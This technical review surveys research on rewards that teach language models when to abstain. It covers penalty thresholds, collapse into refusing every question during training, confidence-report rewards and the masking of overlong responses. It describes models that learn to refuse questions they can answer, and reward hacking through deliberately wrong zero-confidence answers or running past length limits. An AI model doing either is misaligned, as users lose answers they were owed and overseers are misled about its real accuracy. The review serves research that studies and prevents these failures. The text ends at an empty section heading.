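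Llama lost fewer right answers for each wrong answer it avoided when it had no documents to consult. Without documents, switching from the binary to the neutral reward cut its wrong answers from 63.3% to 20.5% and its right ones from 36.7% to 31.0%, averaged over four sets of questions. With documents, the same switch cut wrong answers from 47.7% to 18.8% and right ones from 52.2% to 44.4%.

Two models can behave very differently when given the same score for abstaining. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions with four options. Each cell below gives the percentages of questions that the model answered correctly, answered wrongly and abstained on.

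| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Granite 2B | Qwen 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0 | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 0.375 | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7.0 | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 15.0 / 6.0 / 78.0 | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16.0 |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41.0 |

The top row fits the theory. A blind guess among four options has a 25% chance of being right, so at that threshold a model never gains by abstaining, and neither model abstained. At a reward of 0, Granite, the weaker model, abstained almost five times as often as Qwen, and at 0.3 its training collapsed and it refused every question. The test set had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little.

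A reward for abstaining also has no effect if the model never abstains. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems with open-ended answers, Granite abstained on only 0.03% of questions before reinforcement learning. After training with an abstention reward of −0.25, the rate was zero. Jha and colleagues got around this by first training Granite to say "I don't know" to questions it had got wrong. The abstention rate then rose with the reward, from 5.4% at −0.95 to 96.1% at 0. But the extra stage seems to have damaged the model. At −0.95 it answered nearly every question and got only 25.2% right, about half its original score.

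Mohamadi and colleagues give clearer evidence that a model can learn which questions to skip. They trained a small model on 80,000 logic puzzles, changing only the penalty λ. With no penalty, it got about 15% wrong and almost never abstained. With penalties of 1, 2 or 5, it got fewer than 2% wrong, abstaining on 5–10% of the easier puzzles and 60–95% of the harder ones.

### Prices that vary by question

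A fixed reward for abstaining already makes a model's behaviour depend on difficulty, because the model scores best by abstaining when its chance of answering correctly is too low. Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) nevertheless argue in *TIAR* that the ternary reward treats all questions as equally difficult. They estimate p for each question as the share of right answers among the attempts in its GRPO group, and derive a reward of 1 − 2p for abstaining, which runs from +1 on questions the model always gets wrong to −1 on those it always gets right.

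This doesn't change when the model should abstain. An attempt is still worth 2p − 1 and abstaining is worth 1 − 2p, so abstaining is better exactly when p is below 0.5, as under the ternary reward. But the difference between the two doubles. At p = 0.3, abstaining is better by 0.8 instead of 0.4, and at p = 0.7 it is worse by 0.8 instead of 0.4.

The final version of TIAR has the same threshold. Using the new reward directly changed the mean and standard deviation of each group, which weakened the signal for right answers on hard questions. Pan and colleagues therefore calculate advantages from the ordinary ternary reward and then add 1 − 2p to the advantage of each abstention. In a group with two right answers, four wrong ones and two abstentions, the added term raises each abstention's advantage from 0.30 to 0.63. With four right and two wrong, it lowers the advantage from −0.30 to −0.63,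 and with three right and three wrong, the advantage stays at zero.

A wider margin could still help a model learn faster, but the results are weak evidence for that. TIAR beat the ternary reward on 17 of 31 test sets after a single training run, and a fair coin flipped 31 times has about a 36% chance of landing heads at least 17 times.

Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, do move the threshold. Their method, AWA-RL, trains a model that answers questions by searching Wikipedia. A right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. They estimate p for each question using a model that never abstains, then set the reward for abstaining at 1 − p^γ, where γ, the "courage" factor, lies between 0 and 1. If p stays at its estimate, the model should answer when p > 1 − p^γ. That threshold is 0.5 for γ = 1 and about 0.25 for γ = 0.2. A further adjustment lowers the reward for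 abstaining when a batch has more abstentions than expected and raises it when there are fewer.

When training started from a model that had already learned to search, the model trained with γ = 0 answered 55.2% of questions correctly and almost never abstained. With γ = 0.2, it answered 52.9% correctly and abstained on 19.2%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 55.9% to 66.2%. The question-specific reward for abstaining also did modestly better than a fixed one. With γ = 0.25, the model was right on 50.9% of all questions and 66.4% of those it answered, compared with 48.8% and 64.9% for a fixed reward of 0.2.

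Zhang and colleagues call γ = 0.2 the sweet spot because it has the highest "RA-F1", a metric they present as new. Its formula is the same as that of the F-score in SimpleQA, so answering raises it whenever p is above about half the score, or 0.29 for their best model. A threshold this low will favour a low γ. The experiments also show that a model may not learn the threshold its reward implies. With a fixed reward of 0.8, the model should have answered only when it had at least an 80% chance of being right, but just 74.7% of its answers were right.

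In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) instead reward or penalize abstention according to whether the question can be answered. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on a mix that included unanswerable questions, such as problems with a missing condition. On these, "I don't know" earns 0.3, plus 0.7 if the model correctly explains what is missing. On answerable questions, a right answer earns 1, a wrong one 0 and "I don't know" −1. If a question is certain to be answerable, the model therefore scores better by guessing, however poor its chances. Suppose the model has an even chance of being right if the question is answerable, and can explain what is missing if it isn't. Abstaining then has the higher expected score only if there is more than a 60% chance that the question is unanswerable.

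After training, the model refused 68.1% of unanswerable questions, up from 9.4%, and its accuracy on answerable ones rose from 48.8% to 57.2%. Training the same way without unanswerable questions raised that accuracy to 67.5%, so learning to refuse made the gain about ten points smaller. When Liang and colleagues removed the penalty for needless abstention, the model refused 82.4% of unanswerable questions, but it also said "I don't know" to 36.2% of answerable ones, compared with 20.4% with the penalty.

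### Choosing the price

Which model is best depends on how much harm its mistakes will do. Mohamadi and colleagues trained versions of a 4-billion-parameter model on MATH with different penalties. The table shows each version's average reward per problem, calculated from its error and abstention rates, for three possible levels of harm per mistake.

| Training penalty | Right (%) | Wrong (%) | Score if errors cost 0 | Score if errors cost 1 | Score if errors cost 10 |
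|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6 | 11.4 | 0.89 | 0.77 | −0.25 |
| 1 | 87.6 | 6.25 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 62.9 | 2.75 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.35 |

Each version scores best under the penalty it was trained with. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a single model could be best at every threshold if the instructions state which one applies. Mohamadi and colleagues tried this by training one model with varying penalties stated in the prompt. Its abstention rate changed by only 8 percentage points across the range of penalties, compared with 34 for the separately trained versions.

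Ideally, the penalty for a mistake would match the harm it does. Kalai and colleagues consider this impractical for a general benchmark, because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. The value of abstaining also depends on what happens next. On the logic puzzles, querying the λ = 1 model again whenever it abstained, up to 64 attempts in total, raised its share of right answers from 77.5% to 92.5%, but also increased its wrong answers.

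Suppose a right answer saves a user ten minutes, a wrong one wastes an hour, and an abstention has no effect. The model should answer when it has at least an 86% chance of being right. If abstaining sends the question to a colleague who saves the user five minutes, the threshold rises to 93%. But if the user checks every answer, and a check takes two minutes, a right answer saves eight minutes and a wrong one wastes only two. Without the colleague, the threshold is then 20%, so even the hard questions in the example are worth answering.

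## How training can collapse into refusing everything

Chow's rule identifies the questions a model should answer, but training doesn't always find that policy. Reinforcement learning changes a model in small steps, each based on responses the model has just sampled, and those steps can carry it past the right policy to one that refuses everything. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* that this can happen under stated conditions, and they reproduce it in language models.

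### Why a silent model stops learning

Che and colleagues treat the choice to answer as a gate. The model answers a question with probability σ(v) = 1/(1 + e^−v), where v is the log-odds of answering. At v = 0 it answers half the time, and at v = −5 it answers 0.7% of the time. If q is its chance of being right and λ the penalty for a mistake, an attempt has an expected score of m = q − λ(1 − q). Abstaining scores 0, so the question's expected reward is σ(v) · m, and a gradient step changes v in proportion to:

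σ(v)(1 − σ(v)) · m

The factor before m is the slope of the gate. It is 0.25 when the model answers half the time, about 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time, and about 0.0001 when it answers 0.01% of the time. A model that almost never answers therefore gets almost no evidence that answering would improve its score.

The KL penalty is supposed to hold the model near its starting point. With weight β and starting log-odds v₀, its pull on the gate is:

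σ(v)(1 − σ(v)) · β(v − v₀)

This contains the same slope. The distance v − v₀ grows as the model drifts, but the slope shrinks much faster, so the penalty's pull fades along with the reward signal. This happens because the penalty averages over the current model's outputs, which include few answers once the model has mostly stopped answering. Che and colleagues show that averaging over the starting model's outputs instead would keep the answer rate from falling much below β, but standard training doesn't do this. An entropy bonus, which rewards varied outputs, fades in the same way as the usual penalty.

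The KL penalty for refusing every question is also small. With a KL weight of 0.01 and a starting model that answers 99% of the time, it is about 0.046 points per question.

### How hard questions silence easy ones

A small slope slows learning but doesn't change its direction. Che and colleagues prove that if every question had its own gate, a model with a weak KL penalty would end up following Chow's rule on nearly all questions. Problems arise when questions share parameters.

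In the 100-question example with a penalty of 3, answering only the easy questions averages 0.36 points over all 100, and answering everything averages −0.36. The losses on the hard questions outweigh the gains on the easy ones, so if the model has a single gate for all the questions, every training step pushes that gate towards closing.

The formula above determines how fast the model collapses into refusing. When the answer probability p is small, v falls at a rate of about 0.36p and p falls at about 0.36p², so p ≈ 1/(0.36t), where t is the number of training steps multiplied by the learning rate. The mean reward is −0.36p, or about −1/t. At t = 100, the model answers fewer than 3% of questions and its mean reward is −0.01. The reward curve climbs from −0.36 towards zero and levels off, much as it would in a successful run.

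A real model can partly tell easy questions from hard ones, and Che and colleagues allow for this. Their gate multiplies a confidence signal between 0 and 1 by a learned weight and adds a bias shared by all questions. For the model to start answering easy questions again, the weight must grow large enough to overcome the negative bias. But updates to the weight also shrink with the gate's slope, and the time this takes grows exponentially with the weight required. They prove that the mean reward still rises roughly as −1/t until a recovery begins.

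The collapse needs three conditions, and in their analysis removing any one of them prevents it:

- Answering everything loses points on average.
- The questions share a bounded signal of this kind.
- Abstaining is an action that the model can take during training.

With a penalty of 1, answering all 100 questions earns an average of +0.32 per question, so the example no longer meets the condition on losses. Difficult questions easily meet it. AA-Omniscience, for example, also uses a penalty of 1, and only three models scored above zero when it launched.

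### When a penalty of nine counts as one

These results assume that each update uses rewards at their actual size. GRPO divides rewards by the group's standard deviation, which can erase the penalty the designer chose.

Suppose the penalty is 9 and the model samples eight responses to a question, seven of them abstentions. If the eighth is wrong, the rewards are −9 and seven zeros, and the wrong answer gets an advantage of −√7, or about −2.65. If the eighth is right, its reward is 1 and its advantage is about +2.65. A mistake now counts as much as a success, as it would with a penalty of 1, so the threshold for answering drops from 0.9 to 0.5.

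Che and colleagues show that this happens whenever answers are much rarer than one per group. Under the designer's rule, attempting a question with a 70% chance of success loses 2 points on average, yet GRPO on average reinforces the rare attempts at it. When attempts are common, the larger penalty regains some effect and discourages them. The answer rate on such questions settles at around one divided by the group size, whatever penalty the designer chose. Some training recipes discard groups in which every response earned the same reward, but this doesn't help. The training code has to sample more responses to fill each batch, and the expected drift per response stays the same.

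He, He and colleagues (2026) met the same problem in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, where they trained one model to follow whatever accuracy target the prompt states. A target of 0.9 meant a penalty of 9. Most groups contained only one or two different rewards, and with two, the division cancels the size of the penalty. They dropped the division but still subtracted the group's mean. A 4-billion-parameter model then abstained on about 19% of questions at a target of 0.1 and 49% at a target of 0.9. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% requested. When they put the division back, the abstention rates for different targets became almost identical. They argue that the same effect helps explain why an earlier method, Explicit Risk Thresholding, produced a model whose error rate hardly changed with the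 target.

### The collapse in a language model

For their main experiment, Che and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, on short factual questions with a penalty of 4.5, which puts the threshold for answering at 0.82. Four-fifths of the questions were hard, with success rates of 15–35%, and the model got the rest right at least 90% of the time. Answering every question in such a mix scores about −2.4 points per question on average. Refusing everything raises the average to zero, which is most of the available improvement, since answering only the easy fifth would add just 0.15 or so more.

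The model's first token had to be either an answer marker or a refusal marker, so the researchers could read the exact probability of an answer. They didn't divide by the standard deviation, which rules out the distortion described above. They tracked 500 held-out questions that the model could answer. In all three runs, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps. By step 8,000 it was at most 0.00002.

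The model could still answer the same questions when forced to, and it got 94–97% of them right throughout. For at least 432 of the 500 questions in each run, 256 forced attempts showed with 95% confidence that its success rate stayed above the threshold at every check.

A control run suggests that the hard questions caused the collapse. When the researchers removed the reward signal from the hard questions and kept everything else the same, including the KL penalty, the median answer probability on the 500 easy questions stayed at 1.000. The researchers also measured gradients on a fixed batch at the end of training. In the collapsed models, the reward gradient was zero and the KL gradient was below 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. In the control, the reward gradient had a size of 108.

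In a single run, the 7-billion-parameter version eventually recovered in part. This model was more cautious from the start, and answered only 51% of the questions it could handle when it had the option to refuse. It too collapsed within ten steps, and its answer rate stayed near 0.01% for about 6,000 steps. Between steps 6,310 and 7,943, its median answer probability returned to 1.0, but the mean was only 0.65, so it still refused many questions it could have answered. Che and colleagues had predicted that a model could escape the collapse, but only late in training. It's hard to say from one run how late that would usually be.

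Both models belong to one family, and Che and colleagues chose the mix of questions so that answering all of them would lose reward overall. They didn't test refusals that the models wrote in their own words, and their theory leaves out several features of production training, such as limits on the size of each update. The proof also doesn't fully cover ordinary language models, which use the same parameters to decide whether to answer and to write the answer, although the experiments used such models.

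### Collapse under the ternary reward

TruthRL's model gave fewer wrong answers without learning to refuse every question. Che and colleagues offer three reasons why this doesn't contradict their result. First, TruthRL used a penalty of 1, so replacing the penalty with 1 changed nothing. Second, its training questions may have been easy enough that answering all of them earned more reward than refusing. Third, where the questions were harder, a rising reward could itself be a sign of collapse.

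Wei and colleagues' figures fit the second reason. With retrieved documents, their model got more test questions right than wrong before training, so its attempts gained slightly more reward than they lost. The third reason is weaker, because the trained model still answered about three-quarters of the questions.

Training can still collapse with a penalty of 1. In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B with GRPO and the +1/−1/0 reward on Natural Questions, a set of questions people had typed into Google. With batches of 64, the model quickly began abstaining on every question and stopped learning. Larger batches avoided total collapse, but accuracy still dropped early in training.

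Gao and colleagues attribute the collapse to the groups sampled early in training, many of which contain wrong answers and abstentions but no right answer. In these groups, abstaining has a positive advantage, and because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, that advantage is the same however small the difference in reward. Groups with both right answers and abstentions encourage the model to answer, but there were far fewer of them. Gao and colleagues call the result the "abstention trap". Their model refused in words, the case Che and colleagues did not test.

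KARL, their remedy, bases the reward on whether any response in the group is right. If at least one is, a right answer earns 1, and mistakes and abstentions both earn −1. If none is, an abstention earns 1 and a mistake −1. In the first stage, half the questions instead use a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for everything else, so groups with no right answer to these questions have no effect on the model. The second stage uses the KARL reward for every question. The table below gives the percentages of Natural Questions that each model answered correctly, answered wrongly and declined.

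| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7 / 55.3 / 6.0 | 23.0 / 44.5 / 32.5 |
| 1/0 reward | 56.3 / 43.7 / 0 | 37.0 / 63.0 / 0 |
| +1/−1/0 reward | 34.9 / 11.5 / 53.6 | 11.9 / 5.1 / 83.0 |
| KARL | 42.7 / 16.7 / 40.6 | 26.3 / 24.2 / 49.5 |

KARL kept more right answers than the ternary reward did, but whether it is better depends on how heavily mistakes are penalized. With a penalty of 1, Llama scores 26.0 after KARL and 23.4 after the ternary reward, while Qwen scores 2.1 after KARL and 6.8 after the ternary reward. With a penalty of 3, both models score higher after the ternary reward.

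KARL's reward can also favor risky guesses. In a group of eight responses where the other seven all attempt an answer, attempting has a higher expected reward than abstaining whenever the chance of success is above about 20%. This is because an abstention is penalized if any of the other responses happens to be correct.

The model must still abstain sometimes after the first stage, because the second stage can only reinforce abstentions that the model samples. When Gao and colleagues used the 1/0 reward for every question in the first stage, Llama stopped abstaining altogether and never started again.

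### Reporting confidence instead

Che and colleagues propose training the model without an option to abstain. The model answers every question and reports a confidence c that its answer is right. Whoever deploys the model chooses a threshold and withholds answers whose confidence falls below it. Because training grades both the answer and the confidence on every question, the model cannot collapse into refusing everything during training.

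A Brier score, which seems a natural reward for confidence, can favor wrong answers on hard questions. With higher scores being better, the reward is 1 − (c − outcome)², where c is the model's stated confidence and the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model that reports its true chance of success, q, expects to score 1 − q(1 − q). This is 0.76 at q = 0.4 and 0.91 at q = 0.1, so on a hard question the model gains by becoming less accurate and reporting lower confidence. It can get the maximum score of 1 by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and reporting zero confidence.

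Adding a reward of α for a right answer fixes this. The expected score becomes 1 − q(1 − q) + αq.

| Chance of being right | Brier score alone | With α = 1 | With α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 1.01 | 1.11 |
| 0.4 | 0.76 | 1.16 | 1.56 |
| 0.9 | 0.91 | 1.81 | 2.71 |

With α = 1, the score always rises with q, but very slowly when q is near zero. Che and colleagues therefore recommend setting α above 1, and use α = 2 in their own runs. The extra term doesn't depend on c, so honest reports remain optimal.

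This reward is closely related to the penalties for mistakes in the previous section. Suppose a system draws a threshold t at random between 0 and 1 and answers only if c is above it. A correct answer scores 1 − t and a wrong one scores −t, which makes t the right threshold. Averaged over t, a correct answer scores c − c²/2 and a wrong one −c²/2. Doubling these gives 1 − (1 − c)² and −c², which is the reward for correctness plus the Brier score at α = 1, less a constant. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives the reward this way. Because the same confidence is used for every threshold, the user can choose a threshold later without retraining the model.

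In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) tested the α = 1 version on a 7-billion-parameter model. They trained it on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require facts from two passages, and removed one or both passages from many of them. To measure calibration, they grouped answers by stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy. On HotpotQA, the gap was 0.37 after training for correctness alone and 0.03 with the Brier term, while accuracy was almost the same (63.0% and 62.1%). On mathematics, the Brier term reduced the gap from 0.26 to 0.10 with almost no loss of accuracy.

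They also tried the Brier score alone, starting from a model they had already trained to answer correctly. The model's accuracy fell to zero as it learned to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence. When they applied the Brier reward only to the part of the response that discusses and states the confidence, accuracy held at 62.0%, though calibration was worse than with the combined reward.

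The relative weight of the two terms also matters. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) doubled the weight of the Brier term, which makes a deliberate failure more rewarding than an honest attempt whenever the chance of success is below 50%. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on HotpotQA with passages removed. Training for correctness alone gave 63% accuracy on easy questions and 21% on hard ones. Doubling the Brier weight reduced these to 53% and 10%, while equal weights gave 63% and 20%. Doubling the weight barely changed accuracy on one set of mathematics problems but reduced it to zero on another, so testing on a single dataset can miss the flaw.

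Che and colleagues trained confidence reports with α = 2 on the same mix of questions that had led their models to stop answering. Among questions the 1.5-billion-parameter model could usually answer, the share with a confidence above the threshold rose from 47% to about 80%. The larger model reached 98% in a single run. But a linear function of the model's internal state produced these confidences, so the runs don't show that a model can learn to state them in words.

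### What stated confidence measures

Damani and colleagues' model stated its confidence in words, but those statements were less reliable outside its training data. On six other datasets, the average calibration gap was 0.21, much better than the 0.46 after training for correctness alone. Even so, a user who set a confidence threshold of 0.8 could get far more errors than expected. The model also sometimes gave high confidence to several conflicting answers to the same question.

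Thresholds depend even more on whether confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. On HotpotQA, this model gave a right answer higher confidence than a wrong one 69% of the time, where chance would be 50%. The model was well calibrated on average, but its confidence did not separate many of its mistakes from its right answers. On mathematics the figure was 67%, while a separate classifier trained to judge the correctness-only model's answers reached 78%.

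Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, argues that a model's stated confidence may reflect its commitment to an answer more than the answer's correctness. Four language models answered multiple-choice questions and rated their confidence. Later, they chose whether to show each answer to a user or replace it with "I don't know". Their ratings ranked right answers above wrong ones 51–68% of the time, while the probabilities they had assigned to the answer options did so 62–80% of the time. The ratings were usually better at predicting whether the model would show its answer than whether the answer was right.

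None of these models had trained on a calibration reward, so the finding doesn't rule out the repair. Damani and colleagues' model also ranked answers little better than chance (54%) before its training on HotpotQA. But the finding does mean that a developer can't treat an untrained model's stated confidence as a measure of accuracy, and should check the ranking again after training.

Trained abstention is also competitive with trained confidence reports when the update preserves the size of the penalty. He and colleagues compared their abstention method with Damani and colleagues' reward for confidence reports on eight benchmarks, over accuracy targets from 0 to 0.9. At target p, a right answer earned 1 − p points and a wrong one lost p. With a 4-billion-parameter model, confidence reports scored higher, 0.173 against 0.153. With a 30-billion-parameter model, trained abstention scored higher,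 0.188 against 0.146. When forced to answer, the abstaining models were about as accurate as models trained only for correctness. A tenth of their training examples set the target to zero, which removed the penalty for wrong answers and may have helped keep the models answering.

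## Leaving unfinished responses out of the loss

Reasoning models often write thousands of tokens of working before they answer, and training code cuts off any response that reaches a length limit, usually before the final answer. The designer can score these unfinished responses as failures, penalize length so that fewer responses reach the limit, or leave unfinished responses out of the loss. The last option is truncation masking, which many papers call overlong filtering. The objective then scores only finished responses, so the model can in effect abstain by writing until it reaches the limit.

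### Two ways to raise accuracy

An unfinished response normally scores zero, so accuracy over all responses splits into two factors, as He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, point out:

overall accuracy = share finished × accuracy among finished responses

The share of responses a model finishes is its coverage, and the error rate among those responses is its selective risk. Suppose a model finishes 60% of its responses and gets 50% of those right, for an overall accuracy of 30%. If further training leaves it finishing 45% of its responses and getting 62% of those right, its accuracy on finished responses rises by 12 points, but its overall accuracy falls to 27.9%.

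When unfinished responses count as failures, the model can raise its score by finishing more often or by being right more often when it finishes, and finishing more often may be easier. He, Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics with a limit of 8,000 tokens, which cut off about 40% of its responses at the start. Over the first 100 steps, accuracy among finished responses fell sharply, but overall accuracy rose because the model finished many more responses. Accuracy among finished responses began to recover only after that. It may have fallen because the model was finishing more of the hard problems, which tend to need longer responses, rather than because its reasoning got worse.

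### What each kind of mask rewards

He, Liu and colleagues wanted the model to reason better within the limit, and not merely to write less. They compared three ways of computing GRPO's advantages:

- **No mask:** every response gets the usual (r − mean) / standard deviation, where its reward r is 0 if it is unfinished.
- **Mask after:** finished responses get the same advantage as before, and unfinished ones get 0.
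- **Mask before:** the mean and standard deviation cover finished responses only, and unfinished ones get 0.

The table applies these rules to eight responses to one question, with three right, three wrong and two unfinished. The last column gives the reward that an unfinished response effectively receives, which is the mean under either mask.

| Rule | Right | Wrong | Unfinished | Effective reward for not finishing |
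|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mask | +1.29 | −0.77 | −0.77 | 0 |
| Mask after | +1.29 | −0.77 | 0 | 0.375 |
| Mask before | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0 | 0.50 |

Under the mask-before rule, running past the limit therefore pays better than an attempt with a below-average chance of success.

The policy gradient shows how much incentive to finish each rule leaves. Let p be the share of responses to a question that finish and a the accuracy among them, and write ∇p and ∇a for the parameter changes that raise each fastest. Ignoring the division by the standard deviation, the expected updates are:

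- No mask: p∇a + a∇p
- Mask after: p∇a + a(1 − p)∇p
- Mask before: p∇a

If 60% of responses finish, the mask-after rule keeps 40% of the original push towards finishing. The mask-before rule keeps none of it, so the share of responses that finish can rise or fall, and it will fall if that improves accuracy among those that do finish.

He, Liu and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which already wrote long chains of reasoning, with an 8K limit and 16 responses per question. Under the mask-before rule, accuracy among finished responses kept rising, but the model exceeded the limit increasingly often and its overall accuracy fell. They call this "a form of reward hacking". The mask-after rule gave results between the other two, as expected from the gradients, and overall accuracy still rose.

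He, Liu and colleagues then tested the models on the 2024 AIME, a US school mathematics competition with 30 problems, using a 32K limit that leaves room to finish most responses. All three rules led to the same accuracy, so the improvement that masking had produced among finished responses at 8K gave no advantage at 32K. They suggest that masking may have left too few responses in each batch to learn from. Selection may also explain much of the improvement at 8K. They left the mask out of their final recipe, partly because training without it saved tokens. After the 8K stage, their unmasked model averaged about 5,400 tokens per response at the 32K limit, compared with 12,500 for the starting model, at similar accuracy.

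Whether the masked model was reward hacking depends on the limit it will be used with. With an 8K limit, it was getting worse even as its score on finished responses improved, but with a 32K limit it was as accurate as the others.

### Evidence that masking helps

*DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a widely copied training recipe, argues for masking unfinished responses because length alone doesn't make reasoning wrong, and punishing these responses can confuse a model about which reasoning is valid. With a mask added to ordinary GRPO, training became more stable and a 32-billion-parameter model's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 30% to 36%, a gain of about two of the 30 problems. The scores were averaged over 32 attempts at each problem, so sampling luck probably explains little of the gain, but variation between training runs could explain some of it.

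*AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested masking at four successive length limits while training a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics. Masking clearly helped at 8K tokens, where about 30% of responses initially ran over the limit. The benefit was smaller at 16K and almost gone at 24K, and at 32K the model did better without masking. The table gives the percentage of problems solved after the 32K stage on two years of the AIME and two versions of LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark.

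| Training at 32K | Limit in the test | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench v5 | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With mask | 32K | 70.2 | 62.3 | 52.0 | 45.1 |
| Without mask | 32K | 71.4 | 63.5 | 53.5 | 48.0 |
| With mask | 64K | 72.4 | 64.5 | 53.5 | 45.7 |
| Without mask | 64K | 73.0 | 64.8 | 54.5 | 48.7 |

Liu, Yang and colleagues attribute the unmasked model's lead at 32K to its shorter responses, more of which fit within the limit. If that were the only cause, doubling the limit should close the gap. It mostly does on the AIME, though the gaps there were small to begin with (the standard deviation of a single AIME 2024 score is 0.7 points). On the newer programming problems, the unmasked model stays three points ahead even at 64K, so it must have improved in some way besides giving shorter responses.

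Agentica trained *DeepCoder 14B Preview*, a programming model, with masking at limits up to 32K, and credits masking for the model's improvement beyond that limit. DeepCoder solved 57.9% of LiveCodeBench problems at 32K and 60.6% at 64K, while the model it started from solved 53.0% at both. But Agentica gives no unmasked run for comparison, and the unmasked model in the table above also improved at 64K. At 16K, DeepCoder solved only 45.6%, compared with 50.2% for its starting model, because the shorter limit cut off many of its responses.

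Masking has different effects at different length limits, partly because different kinds of responses run over. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, trained two versions of an 8-billion-parameter model with limits of 8K, 16K and 20K tokens. At 8K, masking helped substantially, and many of the masked responses contained reasoning that was merely long. At 20K, it helped much less, and many of the responses that ran over were repetitive and would probably never have stopped, so scoring them as failures was reasonable.

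Sometimes a model gives the right answer and then rambles until it reaches the length limit. A grader that accepts the answer also rewards the rambling, and masking removes that reward. In the training runs of Liu, Liu and colleagues, repetitive responses made up a growing share of truncated responses without masking, and a lower, stable share with it. They take this as a sign that masking helps a model learn when to stop. But that share would also fall if the model repeated itself just as often and more responses with sound reasoning ran over the limit. At 20K, the masked models did write longer responses than the unmasked ones.

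A designer can also mask only some unfinished responses. *Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests this on programming problems. Its conditional mask applies to a response that reaches the length limit only if the grader hasn't marked it incorrect and its last 128 tokens don't repeat the 128 before them. Even then, the code masks the response only with a set probability. Masking every unfinished response made accuracy rise quickly and then drop. Lighter masking made it rise more slowly to a higher peak, and the conditional mask ended with higher accuracy than either full masking or none. However, responses grew about as fast with a masking probability of 30% as under full masking, so the incentive to write more remained strong.

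With a 4K training limit, a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained with the full method of Li, Huang and colleagues scored 23.3% on LiveCodeBench, against 20.4% with their version of DAPO. When they raised the test limit to 8K, their model reached 24.0% and the DAPO model stayed at 20.4%. The method also changes how they choose the sampling temperature, which controls how varied the responses are, so the mask may not account for the whole improvement.

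### Penalising length

Scoring unfinished responses as failures already penalizes length. *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* (2025) treats it as a length penalty that cuts the reward to zero in a single step at the limit. *PAEC* (2026) describes the result as an "implicit selection pressure" against very long responses. With a limit of 3,072 tokens, about a tenth of responses ran over at first, and the share fell during training.

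Yu and colleagues replace the abrupt penalty with a gradual one, which they call Soft Overlong Punishment. Responses of up to 16,384 tokens receive no penalty. Over the next 4,096 tokens, the penalty grows steadily from 0 to 1, reaching the full point at the limit of 20,480. Right answers earn 1 and everything else earns −1, so an unfinished response scores −2, one point less than a short wrong answer. A response of 18,432 tokens loses half a point, so the extra reasoning has to raise the chance of a right answer by 25 percentage points to make up for the penalty.

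Yu and colleagues report that adding this penalty raised the AIME score from 38% to 41%, and that later changes raised it to 50%. The mask may not have contributed to that final score. They used the verl software, and according to the *Recipe* page for DAPO in its documentation, most of the experiments, including the best one, ran without the mask because it overlapped with the penalty. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still presents masking as a standard component of DAPO.

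The pseudonymous practitioner kalomaze argues in *Don't Exclude Rollouts From Your RL Training Runs* that length penalties and masking don't overlap at all. A length penalty gives the model a reason to be brief by ranking a short right answer above a long one, whereas a mask gives it no reason to avoid running over the limit: "It is the absence of pressure." Users don't discard responses that run too long, so masking trains the model on a different distribution from the one it will face in use. Masking also removes hard problems disproportionately, since they usually take longer.

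The post presents an argument without an experiment, and its main example is weak. Open-R1, Hugging Face's open attempt to reproduce the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, used masking, and its models' test results got worse as their training reward rose. The Open-R1 team reported that larger batches fixed the problem. From the team's graphs, kalomaze thinks the larger batches may only have delayed it, but admits that too many other things varied to show that masking was the cause.

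The gradients above fully support the argument only for the mask-before rule. DAPO, as kalomaze describes it, uses mask-after, and so does *Video-o3* (2026), which masks responses that take too many turns to answer a question about a video. The post criticises mask-after as inconsistent, because unfinished responses count towards the mean but are then left out of the loss. But this inconsistency preserves some incentive to finish. In the ablation by He, Liu and colleagues, mask-before, the more consistent rule, was the one that lowered overall accuracy.

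The post also considers using both techniques, since the penalty might keep responses short enough that the mask stops mattering. Until then, the two can work against each other. Under DAPO's penalty, a right answer that finishes at 20,000 tokens earns about 0.12. If the group's mean reward is 0.5, training makes that response less likely, while the mask leaves a response that runs past the limit unpunished.

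### Why the results differ

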